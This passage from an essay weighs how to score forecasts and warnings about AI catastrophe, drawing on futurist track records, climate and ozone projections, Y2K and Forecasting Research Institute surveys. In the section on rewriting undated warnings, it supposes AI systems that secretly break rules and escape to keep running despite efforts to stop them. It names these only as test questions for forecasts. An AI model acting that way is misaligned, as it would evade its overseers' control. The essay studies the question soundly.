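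The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion the same year. He checked predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score was right more than 10% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%. John Naisbitt's predictions were "too vague to score", as were most of Alvin Toffler's.

Luu also took what he calls a quick, informal look at pessimists such as Paul Ehrlich. Many had again been too vague to score, and the rest tended to predict collapses that haven't happened. This finding is relevant to people who warn about AI, but it is much weaker than the others because he did not grade a full list of predictions.

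The people Luu found more accurate knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, but he admits that he picked them from memory after the futurists had all done badly. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, has won all 23 of his bets, mainly against people who expected something dramatic. His record is excellent, but someone who always bets against big changes will never warn that one is coming.

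### Why the graders disagree

Karnofsky and Luu mostly graded different people, but both discussed Kurzweil. One admirer cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia and credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list and got 7%.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about how to read the votes of volunteers who had graded 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky counted "weakly true" votes as true and "weakly false" votes as false, and found almost three false votes for every true one. He judged Kurzweil's record as a whole to be between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu said that counting "weakly true" votes as true was rounding up, because a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. He added that the totals meant little because volunteers could skip questions.

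*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, shows how much the method of counting matters. With the same votes, 3 of the 105 predictions count as true if the average grade must be below 1.5, 6 if the middle grade must be 1, and 14 if 1 only has to be the most common grade. For one prediction about hearing implants, the most common grade was 1 but the average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

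Vague wording was also a problem in *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier study of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The graders consistently found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to judge true or false.

A commenter on the reply to Luu was at first annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to grade any prediction that something "may" happen. On reflection, the commenter decided Luu was right, because a confident prediction can be wrong and a numerical one can be checked for calibration, but a prediction that something "may" happen can't be used to build a track record. This seems correct, and it means the most cautious authors can end up with no track record.

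People who agree on which forecasts came true can still disagree about how good the forecaster was. According to an Open Philanthropy review, eight experts graded 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and found that about 45% were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the review, thought Kahn and Wiener had meant to be 90 to 95% confident, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks 45% is respectable for interesting predictions, however confident Kahn and Wiener sounded. Their average Brier score depends on the confidence that readers infer. If they meant 90%, it is 0.45, which is much worse than guessing, and if they meant 50%, it is 0.25.

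### Readers who already know the answer

A reader may take "a fair chance" to mean 70% if they know that the event happened, but 30% if they know that it didn't. This would make the author look more accurate than the wording justifies. Lehner and his colleagues expect authors to misremember their own forecasts in this way too.

The researchers tested for hindsight bias by comparing Stratfor reports from 2006 and 2007, which their readers saw years later, with reports from 2011, which the readers saw near the start of the forecast period. If hindsight had helped, the older reports should have scored better. Calibration was about the same for both groups, and the newer reports separated events that happened from those that didn't by 37 points, compared with 15 for the older ones.

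This is only slightly reassuring, because the two groups contained different forecasts. Of the 23 events in the newer group that didn't happen, 14 came from a single report on Sudan. Readers gave that report's forecasts an average probability of 7.5%, and one unusually clear report could have hidden a fair amount of hindsight bias. Lehner and his colleagues say that the result may not hold in general, and they suggest including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

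Hindsight is probably a greater danger with AI. A reader who has used a chatbot will find it hard to judge how confident a 1995 forecast about talking machines sounded, or how surprising it was at the time. For warnings that are still unresolved, an easy solution is to ask readers now what probability they think the author means and to record their answers.

### Scoring an undated AI warning

Suppose a researcher wrote in January 2026 that an AI takeover was "a serious possibility" but gave no date. Three readers each write down the probability of a takeover they think this implies by the end of 2026, 2030 and 2050. The figures in brackets are the Brier scores if no takeover has happened by then.

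| Reader | By 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% (0.0001) | 5% (0.0025) | 20% (0.04) |
| Ben | 5% (0.0025) | 20% (0.04) | 50% (0.25) |
| Chloe | 1% (0.0001) | 10% (0.01) | 80% (0.64) |
| Average of the three | 2.3% (0.0005) | 11.7% (0.014) | 50% (0.25) |

If 2026 ends without a takeover, all three readings will get excellent scores. Ben's score will be 25 times Ana's, but the difference is only 0.0024. A person who was evenly split between a 1% forecaster and a 5% forecaster should then be 51% in favour of the first. It would take about 73 years without a takeover for the evidence to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1. A third forecaster who said 0% would have a perfect score every year until a takeover happened.

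If there has been no takeover by 2050, Ana's reading scores best. If there has been one, her score is 0.64 and Chloe's is 0.04. But the researcher wrote only one sentence, so these scores measure the readers' guesses about what it meant. Averaging the readings hides their disagreement about the warning and gives a forecast of 50%, which teaches nobody anything because it scores 0.25 whatever happens.

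The inferred-probability method works much better on a large number of claims. Suppose an author has made 100 separate, now settled predictions that readers put at about 80%. If the author is well calibrated, between 72 and 88 of them will usually have come true. An author who is right only 60% of the time will usually get between 50 and 70, so the two are easy to tell apart. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish them reliably, because the weaker author would still get eight or more right about one time in six.

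It is therefore possible to check whether an AI researcher's "probably" can be trusted, if enough of the researcher's predictions have come due. A good record would be a reason to take the same person's undated warning somewhat more seriously. It could not show that the warning is true, because the settled predictions would mostly be about what AI can do within a few years, and someone can be very good at those and wrong about whether people will lose control. Lehner's method would exclude Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim at the first step, because the claim begins with "if".

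A forecaster can also score well despite missing a disaster. The Brier score penalises needless alarms and missed disasters equally, and Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. A sceptic who has given every AI catastrophe a probability of zero has a perfect record so far, and would keep it until a catastrophe happened.

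## Scoring predictions that depend on a condition

Most AI warnings, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, depend on a condition. Christiano's "coin flip" applies only if development goes as fast as possible. Lehner's method leaves such claims out. Readers can still score them but need a rule for what to do when the condition isn't met.

### If nobody builds it

A conditional prediction can be treated as void if its condition isn't met, just as a bookmaker usually refunds bets on a tennis match when a player withdraws before it starts. Suppose someone predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by 2030. If nobody builds it by then, the prediction counts neither for nor against the person who made it.

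In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B doesn't, so it is true whenever A doesn't happen. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, the prediction "if anyone builds superintelligence by 2030, everyone will live to 150" will count as true by this rule.

| Superintelligence by 2030? | Does everyone die? | Logician's "if" | Called-off bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Right |
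| Yes | No | False | Wrong |
| No | Either | True | Void |

The two readings can give very different probabilities. Say there is a 2% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2030, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. The logician's statement fails only if somebody builds it and people survive, which has a 1% chance, so the statement is 99% likely to be true. The called-off bet ignores the cases in which nobody builds it:

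probability of B if A happens = probability of both / probability of A

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 1% chance that someone builds it and everyone dies. The probability that everyone dies if it is built is then 1% divided by 2%, or 50%. So 50 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it is built and everyone dies, and refunds the 50 cents if nobody builds it. In the logician's sense, the warning also counts as true if nobody builds superintelligence, so someone who was 99% sure of it might mean little more than that superintelligence is a long way off.

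Treating these predictions as called-off bets has weaknesses too. An author who attaches an unlikely condition to every prediction will rarely be proved wrong, but won't build up much of a track record either. People can also argue afterwards about whether the condition was met. If someone builds superintelligence by a fairly new method and everyone survives, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the method wasn't "remotely like current techniques", so the bet was off. And many conditions are only partly met, so voiding the whole prediction throws away useful evidence.

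### Grading old climate models

Climate scientists have a good way to deal with conditions that hold only in part. Their projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which physics cannot predict. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore treat the projections as "predictions conditional upon a specific forcing scenario". Forcing is the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences impose on the Earth, measured in watts per square metre.

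They searched for models from 1970 to the early 1990s that had been published with both a temperature projection and the forcing used to produce it. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for a total of 17. They then compared each projection with what happened up to 2017 or the year it ended.

Their first test simply compared the predicted and actual warming by date. Their second compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring:

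implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects that forcing will rise by 2 units and the temperature by 1°C. If forcing then rises by only 1 unit and the temperature by 0.5°C, the model projected twice as much warming as occurred by that date. But it correctly predicted half a degree of warming per unit of forcing, so the error came from overestimating emissions.

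| Result | By date | Per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |

The most famous of the 17 came from the NASA scientist James Hansen in 1988. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. It also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because he expected too much methane and halocarbons (gases such as CFCs). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an error of about 21%, which is within the range of uncertainty. Much of Hansen's error therefore came from his assumptions about emissions, and his climate model was roughly right.

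The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the temperature record by date but failed the test per unit of forcing. Like several other forecasters of that decade, Mitchell left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made his modelled climate too sensitive. He also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors cancelled out. This is the best reason to trust the method, because a correction that could only rescue failed predictions would just be a way of excusing them. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests.

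The result has some weaknesses. A projection counted as "consistent" if the gap between model and observation could be zero within the margin of error, so it could pass partly because the comparison was imprecise. Three of the 17 projections were scenarios from a single model, Hansen's, and one of the four graders works at the institute that built it, though the graders published their data and code. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that the right correction isn't obvious, because nobody knows the actual forcing exactly and some kinds of forcing have more effect than others.

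The method also breaks down when events differ too much from the assumptions. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stopped rising after 2000, but in reality it kept rising. That scenario failed the second test even though it came from the same model as the two that passed.

Splitting a projection into these two parts seems uncontroversial. McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate models, divides projections in the same way and treats the emissions forecasts as external to the model. Anyone could check the split because the modellers had published their assumptions years earlier. If they had only said in 2017 that emissions were lower than they had expected, readers would have had little reason to believe them.

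People who predict what AI will do could copy this by stating how much computing power or investment they assume. A forecast that came true late because developers spent less than expected would then look different from one that was wrong about the technology. The second test is harder to copy, because nobody has a formula that links computing power to the danger of losing control.

### When a warning prevents the harm

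Hansen overestimated future halocarbons partly because he could not know how well countries would carry out the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. The warning about ozone had helped prevent the emissions it was conditional on. When a warning does this, people judging it have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had listened.

Molina and Rowland's 1974 estimate of the eventual ozone loss assumed steady emissions, and we can check that condition fairly well. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, shows that emissions of ozone-destroying gases grew steadily until 1975. They then stayed level until 1984, as consumers boycotted CFC sprays and manufacturers found new uses for CFCs in electronics. Emissions rose quickly again until 1987 and then fell. Because the condition did not hold, the estimate can't be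 scored as right or wrong.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-destroying gases and their production grew by 3% a year. Ozone in the simulation fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the lower tropical stratosphere, it held steady until about 2053 and then almost vanished within five years, through the same kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer.

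The chemistry in this simulation is trustworthy because scientists have tested it against the real atmosphere. But the prediction is also conditional, and its condition, that CFC production grows by 3% a year, is much more doubtful. People would have noticed the damage long before 2065, and it is hard to believe they would have kept making more CFCs every year. The 67% is therefore a good estimate of what unlimited growth would have done to the ozone layer, but a poor guess at what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol.

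### The year 2000 bug

It is much harder to tell what would have happened without the work on the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Many people expected computers to fail everywhere on 1 January 2000, and companies and governments spent up to $500 billion to prevent it. Hardly anything went wrong. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's preparations, said soon afterwards that the world as we knew it would have ended if people had stopped working on the bug two years earlier. They didn't stop, so his claim is void for the United States.

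In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) looks at places where the condition was closer to being met. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy was fine, and so were the many small businesses that had done little or nothing. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that it would have been better to protect a few critical systems and fix the rest if they failed.

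*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the repair effort but concedes that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggests that outsiders knew little about how much other countries relied on computers, and that those countries made more repairs in the last two months than anyone realised. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also credits the fixes that software makers sent worldwide.

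Quiggin replies that shared fixes don't fit the original warning that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He asks why Australia couldn't have relied on other people's work if Italy could. His reply seems strong for the chips inside lifts and machinery, which nobody could repair from a distance. It is weaker for ordinary software, because somebody had to write the fixes that everyone else used.

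Some of the best evidence about Y2K arrived before January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The consultancy Gartner had also estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. Quiggin says that no critical system failed in 1999, so the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That goes slightly too far, because the lack of critical failures in 1999 made a large number very unlikely but was weaker evidence against a few. If there were going to be ten critical failures, each with a 35% chance of coming early, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would have been about 1%. If there were going to be three, it would have been 27%.

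On balance, the warning was probably right about a good deal of old financial software and wrong about embedded chips and a general collapse.

Quiggin also explains why so few officials questioned the spending. Anyone who recommended it was safe from blame, because a lack of problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". If there has been no AI takeover by the end of 2029, some people who warned of one may likewise be tempted to credit the safety work that their warnings inspired. They may be right, but if they always give this explanation, the absence of a predicted catastrophe can never count against a warning.

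Readers can guard against this by looking at places where people did not act. Suppose a reader in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that the Y2K bug would cause serious failures if nobody fixed it. In a country that had fixed everything, a quiet new year might be 95% likely if the bug was dangerous and 99% likely if it wasn't, so seeing one would lower the reader's belief only to 49%. In a country that had done little, a quiet new year might be 20% likely if the bug was dangerous and 95% likely if it wasn't, so seeing one would lower the belief from 50% to 17%. If that country also benefited from fixes made elsewhere, the 20% might rise to 60%, and the belief would fall only to 39%. The argument about who benefited from the fixes therefore matters a great deal.

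It also helps if people say in advance what they expect. According to *Y2K*, on John Quiggin's blog, sceptics predicted during 1999 that nothing much would happen even to the schools, businesses and countries that had done little to prepare, so they can't have made up this test afterwards to suit the result.

AI takeover has no comparison case like Italy, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. For smaller harms, though, people could compare developers who take a precaution with those who don't.

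### Questions chosen for what the answers would change

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict events, has tried to find near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. They asked each how likely AI was to cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100, and which earlier events would change that estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them.

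Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick judgments to help pick a short list. The superforecasters then gave slower estimates for the short list, while 11 experts each answered a few of the same questions. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The estimate for extinction if it doesn't happen then follows, because the two must average out to the present estimate:

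belief now = chance of yes × belief after yes + chance of no × belief after no

A question is informative if its answer would move belief a long way and isn't already almost certain. The researchers measured this as the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. These are some of the results:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, housing or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
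| By 2030, an AI passes one particular Turing test (a popular question on forecasting sites) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and reliably does what people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters rated the team's questions for 2030 as, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The sites weren't trying to find informative questions, so this isn't surprising, but it shows that people can do better by trying. The question the superforecasters rated highest was whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then find that the world's response had not reduced the danger. Even learning the answer to that question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty.

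The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The 2030 questions would remove an average of 0.6% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for the later questions. So the experts, who are the more worried group, expect to learn fairly little from this decade's answers.

The numbers are fragile. The question about AI shutting people out of voting or banking ranked first for 2030 among the superforecasters because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Two of the superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their overall estimates between surveys several months apart, a bigger change than the answers to most of the questions would have caused. Nobody knows whether people are good at conditional forecasts, and many of these forecasters at first gave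 figures that could not all be true together.

The question about a capable and reliable AI also combines two outcomes. If there is no such AI by 2070, either nobody has built a highly capable AI or somebody has built one and it was unsafe. That result would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters thought the most likely reason was that nobody had built a highly capable AI. A good conditional question should separate the two outcomes, as the called-off bet does.

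In another of the institute's projects, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other during the study. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of further progress produced no such demonstration. Encouragingly, each side can name something that would count against its own view.

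Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turns four of the most informative questions into pairs that anyone can forecast. For each pair, forecasters estimate how likely extinction is if an event happens and how likely it is if the event doesn't. One of the two questions will always be void, and the other won't resolve until 2100 unless extinction happens earlier.

### Rewriting an undated warning

Take the warning "If companies keep making AI more capable by present methods, people will eventually lose control of it." It could imply these claims, all of which would settle by the end of 2029:

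1. If a developer trains a model with ten times as much computing power as any model of 2026, an AI system will keep running for 30 days on computers its developer doesn't control, despite efforts to stop it.
2. If independent testers give the same test of secret rule-breaking to the best models of 2027 and 2029, the 2029 models will break the rules at least as often.
3. If an AI system accidentally kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2028, its developer will still be selling systems of the same kind a year later.

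A reader who gives the warning a 20% chance of being true might use these figures:

| Claim | Chance it comes true if the warning is true | Chance if the warning is false | Belief if the claim comes true | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Escape | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 2. No improvement | 70% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| 3. Weak response | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |

For the first claim, an escape multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 30/5, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%. If there is no escape, the odds are multiplied by 70/95, which lowers the probability to 16%. The claim has a 10% chance of coming true overall, so the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is about 20%, the same as the reader's starting probability.

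If a claim's condition isn't met, the claim is void and belief mostly stays at 20%. The third claim is an exception because a deadly accident would itself be evidence. The reader should first adjust their belief for whether the accident happened, then for how people responded to it.

If the first two claims both fail, belief drops to about 8%, and if both come true, it rises to about 72%. These figures are calculated as if the claims were separate pieces of evidence. But the same flaw in training could cause both secret rule-breaking and escapes, so the true changes would be smaller.

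All the percentages are invented, and they are probably generous, because by the institute's measure the first claim would remove about 9% of this reader's uncertainty, more than either group expected on average from any of its questions for 2030. The person who gives the warning can replace them with their own. Someone who believes that a dangerous AI would hide until it was sure of winning might give an escape by 2029 a 5% chance whether or not the warning is true, so neither an escape nor its absence would count as evidence. Someone who gives an escape a 90% chance if the warning is true would have to lower their probability that it is true from 20% to below 3% if no escape happened. Readers would learn more about the warning from either answer, written down now, than from another statement that the danger is serious.

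## The record, knowledge and interests of those who warn

Few people who warn about AI have written down what they expect to see before the catastrophe, and many readers therefore judge the warning by the person who gives it. Yudkowsky has thought about the danger for a quarter of a century, Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology, and the heads of the leading companies are building it. Other people with equally good credentials say there is little to fear, so readers who can't follow the technical arguments need another way to decide whom to trust.

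### What an outsider can find out about rival experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence, and all of them are available for AI to some extent:

| Evidence | What a novice can find out about AI warnings |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A great deal, since both sides write for general readers |
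| How many other experts agree | Something, from surveys and open letters |
| Other experts' opinion of them, including degrees and prizes | Who is good at building AI, but not who is good at foreseeing catastrophes |
| Interests and biases | A fair amount, on both sides |
| Track record | Something about AI progress, nothing about AI takeover |

Goldman thinks novices can seldom judge the arguments directly, because they can't check the premises. But they can watch experts debate, and if one rebuts everything the other offers without being rebutted, that expert probably knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show practice. This test doesn't help much with AI, where each side has published a rebuttal to nearly everything the other has said.

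Goldman defines experts in the full sense as people who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use it to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly. Nobody can yet check whose beliefs about superintelligence are true, so we can identify experts on AI takeover only in the weaker sense. Hinton's Nobel Prize, for example, is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks but much weaker evidence that he knows how a superhuman one would treat people.

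Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do become checkable in the same way. A forecast of AI takeover also becomes checkable, but too late for the answer to be of much use.

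A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for dropping Goldman's problem altogether. It accepts that novices can't settle the issue themselves, but questions whether they can reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts. That is a serious worry for a juror, who has to pick a side, but a reader deciding only whether to raise an estimate from 10% to 15% can make do with weaker evidence.

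### A checklist for Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked on national security in the White House, tried to turn this kind of judgment into a checklist. Their 2017 book *Warnings* is about "Cassandras", named after the princess in Greek myth who could foresee disasters but was never believed. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, they explain that they developed a template, the "Cassandra coefficient", from past cases including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

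The template has 24 factors in four groups. According to The Washington Times (2017), the user gives each group a score of high, medium, low or absent. These are some of the questions, mostly as Clarke explained them to Big Think:

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| The warning | Has it never happened before? Is it complicated? Does it sound ridiculous? |
| The decision makers | Is anyone clearly responsible? Do they have other plans? Do they understand the science? |
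| The person warning | Is this a recognised expert who relies on data and feels a duty to speak? |
| The critics | Do they find fault with the data, or just dismiss the warning? Is anyone paying them? |

There is no formula for combining the answers. Garber (2017) notes in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that Clarke and Eddy leave this to the analyst's judgment.

Clarke says the template can help to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". The Washington Times describes it as a way to estimate whether people will accept a warning, and most of the factors suit that purpose better. A busy official and an irritating expert can explain why a true warning went unheeded, but a false warning about something complicated and unprecedented could also come from an irritating expert and reach a busy official.

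A few of the factors do concern whether a warning is true. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, and that none of the experts can do so. Molina and Rowland's ozone warning survived this kind of test. But at the same event, Clarke said that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. A rise of six metres by 2050 would have required about 18 centimetres a year, and the sea is rising by roughly half a centimetre a year. He told Big Think that critics of the climate scientist James Hansen, who also expects a fast rise, never say that his data are wrong. But someone with accurate data on how high the sea stood in a warm period long ago can still be wrong about how soon it will reach that height again. Most disputes about AI risk are also about what to infer from the data.

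Clarke and Eddy applied their ideas to AI by asking whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. He gave them an undated warning that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. They report that he and his supporters reject a "wait and see" approach, which they class as "satisficing", or settling for a response that is good enough.

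Clarke and Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017) presents Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra on AI, but he was an odd choice by the book's own criteria. Clarke says that Cassandras are internationally recognised in their field, rely on data, and have typically never predicted a disaster before. Yudkowsky had no conventional credentials, argued mainly from theory, and had already predicted a different disaster. Hinton and Bengio fit the description much better, although neither was yet known for warning about extinction when the book came out.

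A professional investor who reviewed the book tested the coefficient on Madoff, whose fund paid old investors with new investors' money. The analyst Harry Markopolos took his calculations to American regulators six times, but they failed to stop the fraud. The investor found that ten of the 24 factors supported the warning, eight clearly didn't, and six were unclear. He scored Markopolos high, the decision makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low. He concluded that, using the coefficient, he would have given warnings about Madoff a somewhat low priority.

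That is a poor result for a true warning, especially one of the book's own cases. This is one person's scoring, and Clarke and Eddy would probably score Madoff differently, but that would mean the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. The investor also began applying the factors to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda before 2001 and a joke warning about "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water. He answered "maybe" to each one.

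A more basic problem is that Clarke and Eddy built the template from warnings that came true. Suppose 80% of the people who gave true warnings were recognised experts with good data. If 20% of those who gave false warnings were too, this trait has a likelihood ratio of 4 and is very useful, but if 80% were, the ratio is 1 and the trait is useless. Their cases give only the percentage for true warnings. The investor makes a similar point about the analyst the book praises for foreseeing Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies, and he ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between the good warnings and the bad ones. Mazur included false alarms, so his finding that scientists' warnings were true more often is better evidence about sources than anything in the coefficient.

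### Yudkowsky's predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried that newcomers were adopting this view because they admired Yudkowsky. So he collected some of Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), and he counts two as fairly clear failures.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably wipe people out unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably in 2008 or 2010. (As Asterisk's *More Was Possible* recalls, he had founded his institute the year before in order to build superintelligence, and only later turned to preventing it.)

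Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with some deep insights writing a program in a basement that was clever enough to rewrite itself. He thought it would need little computing power and the world economy could then grow many billionfold in a short time. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which have both since turned out to be crucial. But Hanson also praised Cyc, which tried to produce intelligence from an enormous collection of hand-written facts and now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel adds that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, while the arguments for it still had large gaps.

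Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full list would look better. He argues that Yudkowsky's probability deserves no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long time, but he doesn't advise anyone to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel's own estimate was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for this century.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that most people lack an embarrassing record only because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted to correct for this and still give great weight to Yudkowsky's way of seeing the problem. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily estimate probabilities unusually well. That seems right, and it matters here because judging a warning's credibility means estimating how likely it is to be true. Yudkowsky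 deserves a lot of credit for noticing early that AI might be dangerous, but he could still have greatly exaggerated the danger.

Ngo also thought that an exact figure rarely changes what people should do. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, gave a counterexample. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it matters in half of them. (Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand and wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had meant it.)

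One complaint in the discussion of Garfinkel's post was that its neutral title suggested a balanced assessment, but the post listed only negative examples. Garfinkel defended using old predictions by saying that recent ones are harder to judge. He later said that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

He was right to reconsider, because it matters a great deal how the predictions were chosen. If a reader thinks Yudkowsky's confident predictions are equally likely to come true 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and two predictions drawn at random both turn out to be wrong, the probability the reader gives to the 90% rate should fall from 50% to about 4%. If Garfinkel had instead searched through a hundred predictions for the two worst, those two failures should hardly change that probability, because even someone who is right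 90% of the time would have about ten failures to find. Neither the successes Clarke and Eddy picked nor the failures Garfinkel picked can be used to estimate a success rate.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on at least one later prediction. In early 2022 Christiano recorded that he gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened, which should double a reader's odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster on such questions. This is only one question, and both men thought the event unlikely, but superforecasters had given it just 2.3%.

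### Specialists against skilled forecasters

The superforecasters' figure came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. For several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Even with prizes for persuasive arguments, the two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together.

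In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI ability, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. The specialists had given the mathematics medal a probability of 8.6%.

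Even if the specialists are also more likely to be right about extinction, a reader's estimate should change only a little. A reader who trusts the groups equally would average their estimates and get 1.7%. Treating 25/10 as a likelihood ratio in the specialists' favour raises the reader's trust in them from 50% to 71%, and the weighted average to just under 2.3%. In practice the effect should be smaller, because the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they predicted.

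Accuracy about AI progress matters mainly for the early steps of a warning, such as Carlsmith's first, that people can build highly capable systems. Suppose a sceptic gave capable AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and catastrophe a 10% chance if it did, for a total of 5%. If much faster progress than expected led the sceptic to raise the 50% to 90%, the total would rise to 9%. It couldn't exceed 10% without some other reason to worry. Many superforecasters already thought human-level AI likely by 2100, so underestimating the speed of progress explains only part of their low estimate of the risk.

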